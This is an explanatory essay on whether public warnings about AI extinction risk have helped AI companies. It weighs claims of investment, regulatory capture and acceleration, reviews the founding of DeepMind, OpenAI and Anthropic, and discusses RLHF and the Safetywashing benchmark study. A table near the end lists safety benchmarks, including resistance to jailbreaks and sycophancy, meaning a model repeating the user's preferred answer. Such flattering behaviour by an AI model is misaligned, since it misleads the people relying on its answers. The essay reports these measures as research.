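# Do warnings about AI benefit AI developers and military surveillance? The claims and the evidence

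## What is being claimed when people say AI warnings serve AI developers and the military?

For more than a decade, some of the people who build or study artificial intelligence have publicly warned that it may cause a catastrophe. Their most serious warnings are about existential risk, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Some of them run frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that train the most capable AI models. Others work in AI safety, the research and advocacy that aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems, especially very capable ones. Critics say the warnings help the industry by attracting money, shaping regulation in its favor, speeding up the technology's development and making it easier to adopt for military surveillance.

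Andrew Ng, who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI and co-founded Coursera, made this claim at a summit in New Delhi in October 2026. According to NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026), he said that talk of AI ending the world had been "great PR" and an effective way to convince investors that a company's technology is powerful. He named a third incentive, regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry rather than the public. He argued that a company that has spent billions on training models would like governments to block the rivals who give theirs away. He spoke a few weeks after Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of acting irresponsibly, and after Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10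 per cent.

Ng combined three assertions that each need their own evidence. He thinks that the extinction claim is ridiculous, that companies have reasons to make it anyway, and that making it gets them what they want.

### Motive and effect

Whether executives warn about AI in order to profit is a question about motive, and the evidence for it is what they believed, when they began to say so and what they lost by doing so. Even sincere warnings could help the industry, so whether they do is a separate question about effect. The incentive Ng described doesn't answer either question, because it shows that someone stands to gain but not that they acted for that reason or did gain.

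Three AI executives were discussing the dangers of AI before they had AI companies to promote, which is evidence against a commercial motive. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* reports that Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was involved in a debate about the dangers of superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in technology. Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014, before he had any business in the field. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. The essay also cites people who warn at their own expense, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement clause although this could have cost him $2 million in equity.

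That record makes it hard to believe that these men invented the fear to sell a product. But a company could still repeat an old belief more loudly, or at better-chosen moments, because doing so is profitable. NDTV Profit reported that Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, suggested something similar when she told the BBC that some of the alarm could be marketing ahead of stock market debuts.

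Other critics infer from AI companies' conduct that their warnings are insincere. When industry leaders signed a one-sentence statement on extinction risk in May 2023, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) replied that signatories who feared existing systems or their immediate successors should shut their data centres at once. In *Dear AI Companies* (June 2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport argued that companies must stop building their products if they believe these may destroy the species, and that otherwise they are spreading anxiety for the benefit of their shareholders. He calls the practice "doom trolling" and compares it to Ford announcing that its trucks might burst into flames, then blaming less cautious carmakers for its need to keep selling them.

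The dilemma leaves out the companies' own answer. Richard Seymour, a critic on the left, writes in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that the companies' answer is that if conscientious people do not build the technology, worse people will. That reasoning may be convenient or wrong, but a person can believe it honestly, so continuing to build does not show that a company's leaders disbelieve their warnings. Seymour does not doubt the good faith of Coxon and Hubinger, but he objects to the effect of their words.

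Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, make the same argument more formally. They list ways that talk of existential risk benefits technology companies, including publicity, recruitment, investment and influence over regulation, and add that well-meaning academics can promote corporate interests without intending to. They collected these arguments from other writers and did not measure any of the benefits. Elsewhere in the paper, they say people disagree about whether companies benefit at all, which seems the more accurate description.

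### Seven claims about effect

AI warnings could produce the alleged benefit in several ways, and evidence about one rarely settles whether the others occur. Two terms help distinguish them. Capability work is research and engineering that enables AI systems to do more. Legitimation means making an activity appear acceptable or responsible, so that it meets less resistance.

| What warnings allegedly do | Mechanism the claim needs | Observation that would count against it |
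|---|---|---|
| Found companies | Fear that someone else will build dangerous AI moves founders and donors to start a rival developer | Founders had the plan, the money and the staff before the fear reached them |
| Legitimise capability work | A reputation for safety lowers resistance among recruits, officials and the public | Developers with no such reputation hire and sell just as easily |
| Attract investment | Investors hear "dangerous", infer "powerful" and pay more | Similar companies that never warn raise money on the same terms |
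| Produce favourable regulation | Frightened officials adopt rules that burden small or open rivals most | The rules bind the largest developers and spare the rest |
| Distract from present harms | Attention and legislative time are scarce, so extinction crowds out discrimination or fraud | Attention to both kinds of harm rises together |
| Start races between states | Governments take a warning about power as a reason to get that power first | Government programmes predate the warnings, or officials give unrelated reasons |
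| Ease AI into military surveillance | A supplier's reputation for caution, or talk of grave threats, makes the work look responsible | Agencies buy as readily from suppliers that never warned |

The acceleration claim is the broader charge that warnings made advanced AI arrive sooner. The claims about founding, legitimation, investment and racing all support it.

The claim about surveillance depends on foundation models being dual-use, meaning that they can be used for both civilian and military or security purposes. Foundation models are large models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. A model that can summarise contracts for a law firm can also summarise intercepted messages for an intelligence agency. Whether the agency may use it that way depends on the law and on the developer's usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with its models. The gravest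 worry is mass surveillance, which means collecting or analysing information on large numbers of people without individual suspicion.

People with little else in common make these claims. On the left, Seymour objects that talk of extinction calls for unprecedented investment and hides the damage AI already does. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies to the cigarette makers of the 1950s, who responded to evidence of harm by urging more research. He argues that AI executives instead direct attention to dangers that have not happened yet. He offers no evidence of a plan, and thinks executives more likely noticed that the story was useful than agreed on it in secret.

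Advocates of open-source AI worry most about regulation, since rules written for dangerous models could also cover models that anyone can download and run. Ng shares this worry, as do some politicians and commentators on the American right. David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, addressed Amodei and Altman in a September 2026 post, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reprinted. He wrote that they should slow down without waiting for Washington if their unreleased models frighten them, and that the public may conclude they want regulatory capture if they insist on their preferred rules first. He added that the companies have a commercial reason for caution, because they face heavy product liability if their models enable a damaging cyberattack.

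*David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks went further and suggested that somebody had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation. The closest thing to support is in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC* (Wilcox, 2026), which cites reports that a communications firm sought interviews for Coxon. This is evidence of promotion, but it does not show that Anthropic arranged it.

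President Trump makes a different claim, although it often appears in the same news reports. In posts quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Will be bigger than internet’*, he called the warnings a hoax and begged Americans not to "kill the Golden Goose". He sees the warnings as a threat to the industry, whereas Ng thinks they help it. Someone who holds both views needs to explain how they fit together, for example by arguing that a rule that ruined small developers could shrink the industry while enriching its leaders.

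Finally, some people in the safety movement make the acceleration claim against their own side. They think the danger is real and regret that publicising it helped persuade others to build the technology. The standard example, which Seymour mentions, is that fear of AI was part of the case for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to Google's DeepMind.

### Criti-hype and the *Nature* editorial

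The suspicion that alarm can work as advertising predates the arguments of 2026. In a 2021 essay on technology criticism, Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, called this "criti-hype", defined as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype", as quoted in Jacobin. The critic accepts the seller's inflated account of what a product can do but calls the product terrible instead of wonderful, so readers still come away with the inflated account. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* later took up Vinsel's essay.

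By 2023 writers were applying the idea to AI. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* observed that prominent promoters of technology were also prominent in warning of its dangers, though it allowed that they might be sincere. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* added that boosters and doomers both described the technology as awesomely powerful, and that the industry now seemed to believe its own myth. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, October 2026) made the same point to business readers.

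The criti-hype argument has two limits. It describes a style of criticism, but evidence is still needed that this style changes what investors or officials do. It also assumes that claims about the technology's power are exaggerated. If a model can do what a warning describes, a critic who repeats the description is reporting accurately. A company can also convey danger through its conduct, as Anthropic did when it restricted the release of its model Claude Mythos Preview. Whether that conduct is hype depends on whether the model has the abilities the company describes.

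The journal *Nature* gave the complaint scientific standing in June 2023 with an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today." Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, quote its conclusion that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." Bristow and colleagues cite the editorial for the claims that such narratives let a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the debate on regulation, and that they encourage investment by fuelling a race for the most powerful systems.

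In *Nature and the machines*, the philosopher Price and the historian Connelly argue that the editorial was a serious failure of judgement because an influential journal must consider the consequences of being wrong, and *Nature* had not. This is a good reply to the advice to stop talking about extinction. It does not refute the claims about executives and investment, because people can profit from giving a warning that deserves to be heard.

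### What a causal claim needs

Anyone who says that warnings cause investment, laws or surveillance contracts is making four claims. The first is that the warnings came before the result. The second is that a mechanism, or series of steps, connects the two. The third is a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened without the warnings. The fourth is about the size of the difference, which could be anything from a tenth of a per cent to half the market.

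The last two commitments belong together. Write I₁ for the investment that took place and I₀ for the investment that would have taken place without the warnings. Then

counterfactual effect = I₁ − I₀.

Nobody can observe I₀, so researchers have to estimate it. They could, for example, compare companies that warn with similar companies that do not, track investment in the days after a prominent warning, or ask investors why they invested. The acceleration claim concerns time rather than money, which makes the estimate harder.

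People arguing in public often skip this step. They see that warnings and investment have both grown and conclude that the warnings were profitable. Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 lent itself to this inference. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reported that the company was valued at around $1.5 trillion in the largest public offering in history. Wilcox wrote that Anthropic had not got there simply by out-innovating its rivals, and pointed to its lobbying and its "relentless, sci-fi warnings".

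The events happened in the right order, but the timing is only a loose fit because Amodei had been voicing the same fear for thirteen years. Ng also described a possible mechanism. The inference still lacks I₀, the investment that would have happened without the warnings. According to WGCU's account of the prospectus, Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year rose 1,300 per cent, to $16.3 billion, so an investor who had never heard about extinction would have had reason to buy the shares.

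Nor has anyone estimated how much frightening talk about AI adds to a developer's valuation. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports how prospective buyers valued the company in the weeks before it listed. Early in October they thought up to $2 trillion was fair. They lowered the figure to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after a briefing on the company's finances, and talked of $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion after the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4 per cent on 5 November. The company's finances and the market's mood moved the valuation by hundreds of billions of dollars. Those changes may include a premium for frightening talk, but nobody has isolated it.

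The direction of the correlation also depends on the month chosen. Stock markets fell in mid-September, two days after Amodei had urged companies to slow down, and Outlook India's *'Russia, Russia, Russia' Hoax* reported that anxiety over AI had contributed. If November were proof that warnings raise investment, September would be proof that they lower it. Neither month proves much, and a general fall in share prices is different from a loss of funding for one developer.

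Warnings and investment could rise together even if warnings don't attract investment. More capable systems may both attract investors and worry researchers. Investment may also lead to warnings, because it pays for stronger models, which prompt new concerns. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field who says he is not worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion, according to Astral Codex Ten, so a founder can evidently raise large sums without predicting doom. This one case cannot show whether predicting doom would have raised more.

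Whether AI could cause a catastrophe is a separate question from whether warnings about it benefit developers or the military. A company that sells smoke alarms profits from talk of fire, but the danger of fire is still real. Seymour argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does, and Ng expects engineers to make AI safe gradually, as they did aeroplanes. Both arguments bear on whether the warnings are true, and the warnings' effect on Anthropic's value makes neither argument stronger or weaker. But if warnings were shown to benefit AI companies, people who think the danger is real would have to ask whether they could describe it in a way that does less for the companies creating it.

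## Did people who feared AI help to create the companies that now lead it?

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all had founders, funders or early staff who feared what advanced AI might do. It is less clear whether the companies exist because of that fear, and even less clear whether advanced AI arrived sooner as a result.

### The charge

Most of these people belonged to two overlapping communities. The Rationalists gathered around the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Effective altruists try to work out how money and careers can do the most good, and many decided that preventing an AI catastrophe was one of the best ways to do so. Both groups worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that can think about any subject as well as a person can, and about the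 superintelligence that might follow.

In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025), Ben Landau-Taylor, who studies industrial economics and works at Bismarck Analysis, argues that the movement warning about AI brought about what it feared. He says it persuaded ambitious people that superintelligence was achievable and would be supremely powerful, and some of them set out to build it. He compares this to environmentalists who opposed nuclear power and ended up with coal plants.

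He also says that in 2013 he warned a couple of leading Rationalists, including the head of MIRI at the time, that a campaign to raise awareness of AGI could inspire people to speed up the research, and asked why they expected it to help. By his account, both already knew the argument and agreed that this outcome was entirely plausible, but neither argued that the benefits would outweigh it.

This is one man's recollection, published about twelve years later. If it is accurate, it matters for how much blame the leaders deserve, but a risk that people foresaw may still not have come about. Landau-Taylor admits that the prediction was partly wrong, too. He and others had imagined a contest with foreign projects on the scale of the Space Race, and what came was commercial rivalry between American companies. (He now expects the movement's lobbying to push governments into the same mistake.)

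Landau-Taylor doesn't share the fear, so he is judging the movement by its own aims. He sees no good reason to expect superintelligence soon, and says that if it were coming in the present era, he would want it earlier, before American institutions decay further.

The philosopher and historian Émile Torres had made a similar case in June 2024, in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*. Torres goes further, finding it plausible that there would be no race to build AGI without the people who warn about it. According to Torres, people who fear AGI would join the race because many of them believe somebody will build it eventually and would rather it were somebody careful. The two critics rely on many of the same episodes, so their agreement adds little evidence until someone checks those episodes.

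### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 with the explicit goal of creating AGI. They were connected to the movement through the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that Yudkowsky had started in 2006 with the engineer Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. According to Salon, Hassabis and Legg both spoke at the 2010 summit, and Hassabis then went to Thiel's mansion to ask for money. Thiel invested $1.85 million, Salon reports. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023), which relays a *New York Times* report, also places the pitch at a party in Thiel's home and adds that Hassabis won Thiel over by talking about the different strengths of the bishop and the knight. Landau-Taylor notes that Thiel was already a donor to Yudkowsky's institute.

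Hassabis might have struggled to raise the money elsewhere. In Tremendous' *Why almost every investor passed on DeepMind* (2026), an angel investor quotes him as saying that initial funding was "very hard" to find. DeepMind had no product, and almost everyone he approached said no. In *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*, the journalist told Ferriss that another prospective investor, the financier David Gammon, was open to investing because he saw something deeply religious in AGI. It seems that in 2010 a person needed unusual beliefs about AGI to consider investing in it. That favours Landau-Taylor's argument, because Yudkowsky's circle was a good place to find such people, although Gammon's interest suggests that it wasn't the only one.

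Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the other investor whom both critics mention. He came to fear AI after a four-hour conversation with Yudkowsky in March 2009, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*. He also sat on DeepMind's board. Landau-Taylor calls him a critical early investor, which probably overstates the importance of his money. Tallinn has said that his fund missed DeepMind's first funding round, joined the second and third, and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company.

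Using DeepMind as evidence about warnings raises a further difficulty. Mallaby traces its founding to a 2009 talk by Legg, who predicted superintelligence by about 2030 and said it might do things people could not control. When an audience member asked how to stop it, Legg giggled and turned the question back. Two years later, on Yudkowsky's website LessWrong, he called AGI his "number 1 risk for this century". He had also written for a mailing list that Yudkowsky set up in 2001. Its advertised topics included strategies to accelerate the Singularity, the moment when AI begins to redesign itself.

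This early circle attracted both people who wanted to build AGI and people who feared it, and Legg was both. The circle introduced DeepMind to its first major investor, Peter Thiel. But excitement about AGI may have mattered at least as much as fear of it, and someone who had spread only the excitement might have helped DeepMind just as well. Thiel also doesn't seem to have invested out of fear. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel thinks the Antichrist is someone like this AI doomer* describes recordings in which he named Yudkowsky as the type of Luddite who could be the Antichrist, though that is weak evidence of what he thought in 2010.

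### OpenAI

Fear is much easier to find in OpenAI's origins. In February 2015, Altman wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* that an engineered virus was a more certain threat than superhuman AI but less likely to kill every human. That June he told an audience at an Airbnb conference that AI would probably end the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies" (Galef 2015, *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*). He also said he had just invested in a company doing AI safety research. Torres quotes the prediction but leaves out the clause about companies. That clause suggests that Altman had both the danger and the business in mind that summer.

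Elon Musk, his co-chair, shared this worry. Fortune (2020) reported that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, had influenced Musk's views, and that Musk helped to fund Bostrom's institute at Oxford. Musk also gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had co-founded in 2014 to raise awareness of such risks. This was a large sum for the field, as GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the yearly budgets of MIRI and Bostrom's institute at about $1 million each.

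Landau-Taylor considers a conference held by the Future of Life Institute the immediate cause of OpenAI. Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety there, and months later they helped found OpenAI. The order of events fits this account, but Musk was already alarmed about AI by then, so the same concern could have led him to the conference, the letter and the company. Knowing what the founders were planning before the conference, or whom they met there, would help show whether it made a difference.

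The founders' public explanation also drew on the fear that one organisation would develop superintelligence alone. According to Elektor's *OpenAI*, Altman said at the launch that AI should be available to everyone rather than belong to a single entity vastly more powerful than any human. That argument would have meant little to someone who had never heard that superintelligence was possible.

Some people who feared AI thought OpenAI's plan was terrible. Within days of its announcement, Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) compared it to posting instructions for a home-made nuclear bomb to every household so that no country could monopolise the weapon. The movement was divided over OpenAI from the start, although Landau-Taylor treats it as a coalition with a shared record.

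The best evidence that the warnings mattered comes from Altman. In 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind to get funding when hardly anyone took the subject seriously, and "was critical in the decision to start OpenAI". He added that Yudkowsky might deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it. Altman took part in the decision to start OpenAI, but he is repeating what he has heard about DeepMind. As Torres acknowledges, Altman was also teasing Yudkowsky, who thinks that these companies will get everyone killed, so he may have exaggerated. Still, it would be odd for him to have invented the influence altogether.

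Money from the movement came later, in March 2017, when Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker close to effective altruism, announced a grant to OpenAI of $30 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) says that its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance with one other member. The grant was for general support, so OpenAI could spend it on capability work. The funders knew about this work, and Good Ventures noted in its summary of the grant that most of OpenAI's effort then went into advancing the state of the art.

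Open Philanthropy's grant came fifteen months after OpenAI's launch, so it can't have created the company, but it could have helped it grow or made it look responsible. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, suspected the latter. By his count the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, and he thought OpenAI's real gain was validation as a safety project. In a later forum discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, one participant recalled that Altman had been relaxed about the money and would have been happy to proceed without it. The discussion also includes a warning that it is hard to establish what difference any one board member makes. If the recollection is right, the grant probably did little to speed OpenAI up, and Karnofsky's board seat may have done little to make it more cautious.

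Tallinn also offered to pay for safety research at OpenAI but in the end put no money in, according to Semafor, which interviewed him. The interview makes Semafor a better source on this than Fortune, which lists him among OpenAI's early backers.

### Anthropic

In 2021 Dario Amodei and six other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Anonymous sources told Semafor that the founders had left in part because they did not believe OpenAI was focused enough on safety. Landau-Taylor, a critic of Anthropic, gives much the same reason. Of the three companies, Anthropic is the clearest case of fear leading people to start a rival developer.

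Much of Anthropic's early money also came from people who shared the worry. Tallinn led its first large funding round, of $124 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who gives heavily to effective altruist causes, also invested. Landau-Taylor also counts $500 million from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, was effective altruism's second-largest donor until his arrest for fraud. FTX bought non-voting shares after the first round, when Anthropic was already well under way.

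Tallinn told Semafor that he invested in AI companies because he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". Whether his investments sped up AI development depends on whether they did displace other money. If each dollar he invested replaced one from an indifferent investor, the company had the same budget and a shareholder who worried more about AI. If his money added to what others would have invested, the company could do more, sooner. Tallinn was glad to have a developer focused on safety, but he also called the founding of Anthropic "proliferation", because another competitor might speed up the rest.

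### Recruits and regrets

The same uncertainty applies to staff. Landau-Taylor says the movement built a recruiting pipeline for the AI companies, and from 2015 invited their leaders to speak and recruit at effective altruism conferences. Prominent members began to criticise the companies publicly in 2022, and the practice became contentious but did not stop. Torres cites a *New York Times* report that many of Anthropic's early hires were effective altruists. Such moves have continued; when the philosopher Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy after years there, he wrote that he would join Anthropic to help design the character of its model Claude.

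Some of these recruits would have worked in AI anyway, perhaps at Google. Others entered the field only because someone convinced them that AI was the world's most important problem. Only the second group added to the total supply of talent, and not all of them do capability work. But a few people can matter a great deal. Semafor's sources describe Amodei, who feared AI long before he joined OpenAI, as a key figure there in advancing the language models that became ChatGPT.

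Landau-Taylor writes that leading members of the movement, whom he doesn't name, now regret helping to launch the companies. Tallinn has expressed something close to regret. He told Semafor in 2023 that "Plan A failed", after Anthropic and other companies he had funded declined to sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause. He still considered Anthropic the most safety-conscious developer he had seen, but was not sure that it or anyone else should be doing such dangerous work.

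He regretted that his money had failed to steer the companies, but he has disputed that it sped them up. He argues that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds, and that without him Anthropic would most likely have taken venture capital from the start. He has an obvious interest in believing this, but it was reasonable by 2021, because OpenAI had already built GPT-3 and several of the people who built it were looking for investors.

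### Would advanced AI have come later without them?

AI was also advancing for many other reasons. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, which convinced much of the field that deep learning worked. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and China's government adopted a national AI plan. Google also had a large research programme, and computation kept getting cheaper. Sutskever helped to build the Toronto network, so at least one of OpenAI's founders was a leading researcher before the movement could have had much influence on his career.

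These rival causes are partly connected to the companies, though. Google's programme has included DeepMind, which Thiel helped to start, since Google bought it in 2014. China announced its plan the year after DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a world champion at Go. Estimating what Google and China would have done anyway therefore requires considering how they would have acted if DeepMind had never existed.

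Defenders of the acceleration claim can also reply that founders with money still had to be persuaded. Musk was rich enough to start an AI laboratory years before he did. Cheap computation made a product like ChatGPT possible, but someone still had to decide that it was worth building. Google had the transformer, the chips and the researchers, yet it was OpenAI that turned a language model into ChatGPT.

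The reply is more convincing for some companies than for others. DeepMind needed money when ordinary investors had little reason to provide it, and the movement's network helped to supply it. OpenAI had wealthy backers, and fear of a monopoly on AGI gave it a reason to exist. Anthropic could probably have found the money elsewhere, but its founders might not have left OpenAI if they had cared less about safety.

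A rough calculation shows how much depends on the missing numbers. Let *p* be the chance that a company would not have existed without the warnings, and *d* the number of months by which advanced AI would have been delayed if it had not. Then

expected acceleration = *p* × *d*.

The following figures are invented for illustration. If there is a 50 per cent chance (*p*) that the warnings brought advanced AI forward, and they did so by 12 months (*d*) if at all, the expected effect is 6 months. That is an average of two possibilities, no effect and a full year. If *p* is 20 per cent and *d* is 6 months, the expected effect is 1.2 months, a fifth as large. The founding histories do not rule out either pair of figures.

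Nobody has measured *p* or *d* for any of these companies. Founders' letters and investors' records from the time might narrow the estimate of *p* by showing what else the founders were considering and who else was willing to pay. *d* is harder to estimate because it depends on how quickly someone else would have done the same work. It could be close to zero if OpenAI's researchers would otherwise have stayed at Google and built the same models there, or years if Google would have gone on treating language models as a research curiosity.

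Adding up separate figures for the three companies would also be wrong, because the total would count some of the same months twice. OpenAI's founders set it up partly in response to DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, so without DeepMind the other two might never have existed. The formula also leaves out help that sped up a company but wasn't necessary for it to exist, such as Open Philanthropy's grant.

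Finally, people who warn about AI also try to slow it down, and any delay they have won must be subtracted. Call it *s*, so that

net acceleration = (*p* × *d*) − *s*.

Suppose, again for illustration, that advocacy has caused 2 months of delay. The net acceleration in the first example then falls from 6 months to 4, and the second example changes from 1.2 months of acceleration to 0.8 months of delay.

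There is some evidence that *s* is above zero. Tallinn told Semafor that Anthropic could have released Claude much earlier but waited to address safety concerns. This delayed a product, but research may have continued. The 2023 open letter asked for a six-month pause, and Musk, who signed it, announced a new AI company four months later. Nobody has added up the delays that advocacy has won, so it is unclear whether the movement has sped up or delayed advanced AI overall.

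## Does safety work make it easier to build more capable AI?

People who worry about AI can speed up its development without founding or funding a company. A safety researcher might invent a technique that makes models more useful, or a test that companies can pass just by building bigger models. A company's safety promises might also win it the goodwill it needs to keep building.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

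The argument about technique mostly concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text. This gives it a lot of knowledge, but it may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers therefore usually train the model to imitate good answers written by people.

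In RLHF, the model then writes several answers to the same prompt and people choose the ones they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model, called the reward model, to predict what people will like. If it gives answers A and B the scores r_A and r_B, the usual formula is

chance that people prefer A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50 per cent chance that a person will prefer the first. If the first leads by two points, the chance is about 88 per cent. The language model then writes many more answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A limited number of human choices can therefore guide training on far more answers than people could read.

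Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 because he expected that any simple plan for making advanced AI safe would involve people judging what it does. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he recalls that most researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on such expensive judgements. He wanted to show that it could work so that they would work on its deeper problems, such as AI actions whose consequences people cannot evaluate. Dario Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him to use feedback from real people instead of simulating it. A team led by Geoffrey Irving finished OpenAI's first RLHF project on language models in 2019, and colleagues later adapted the method for the company's products.

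Christiano still defends the work. He argues that RLHF added little commercial value at the time because imitation worked nearly as well, and that other people would have developed it once it became valuable. He makes what he calls a wild guess that all his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He also thinks that holding RLHF back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then invest more abruptly when they noticed their mistake.

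Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He estimated that ChatGPT had advanced capability work as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, and credited most of its success to RLHF. He doubted that others were about to develop the method, since the only other capability-focused lab using it was Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from OpenAI. Christiano replied that ChatGPT became popular because it was easy for the public to use and few people had noticed how good language models had become.

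Comparing models trained with and without RLHF should help answer this question. OpenAI used RLHF to train text-davinci-003 but not its predecessor, text-davinci-002. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. However, OpenAI had trained the older model on answers that human reviewers rated highly, so both models had learned from human feedback. The newer model may also have had other improvements. A later commenter cited Sydney, Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot, as evidence that training by imitation alone did not produce a viable product, but this argument relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained Sydney.

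Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the size of the effect. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at between $200 billion and $500 billion, so $10 billion would have added 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano guessed that an increase of that size might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, and that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed it by one to four weeks. Habryka thought the $10 billion was three to five times as harmful as other AI investment, because more of it went directly towards AGI. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by three to five gives three to ten weeks. Habryka also thought there was a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference by starting a race, in which case these figures would be far too low.

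Another commenter objected that if someone else would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work did no good either. Christiano answered that doing things sooner matters. That is true, but it applies to the harm as well. If his team brought RLHF forward by two years, say, it gave safety researchers two more years to study its flaws, but it also gave companies longer to profit from it. His defence depends on the extra time having helped the researchers more than the companies.

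### Safety benchmarks that measure capability

Safety research and capability work can also overlap in what they measure. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) defines its title as presenting capability gains as progress on safety. Several of these researchers work at the Center for AI Safety, so the criticism comes from inside the field.

They tested whether models that do well on safety benchmarks are simply the more capable models. They took 26 chat models and collected their scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. After putting the benchmarks on a common scale, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores along which the models differed most. If B_ij is model i's standardised score on benchmark j and w_j is that benchmark's weight, then

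capability score of model i = Σ_j B_ij × w_j.

This single number accounted for 70.8 per cent of the variation in the chat models' results. The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100 per cent means the order is identical, and −100 per cent means it is reversed. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means safer behaviour.

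| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising advanced AI | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
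| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts that bypass safeguards) written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks largely track capability. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another, and TruthfulQA's correlation with general capability was higher.

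These results show that more capable models get better scores on some safety tests. The acceleration claim requires the reverse, that safety research makes models more capable. Safety research could still contribute if companies built stronger models to improve those scores, but companies have plenty of other reasons to build them. A company is more likely to advertise ordinary progress as safety progress. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting one part of a bias benchmark as a safety measure, although the benchmark's designers had included that part as an ordinary question-answering test.

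A safety test sometimes tracks a model's general ability much more closely than the property it is meant to measure does. A well-calibrated model is right 70 per cent of the time when its confidence is 70 per cent. A common measure of calibration, the Brier score, combines the error in the model's confidence with a term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Across chat models, its correlation with accuracy was 95.5 per cent, compared with 20.1 per cent for a measure that isolates the confidence error. The Brier score can still help compare two calibration techniques on the same model, because the model's general ability then changes much less.

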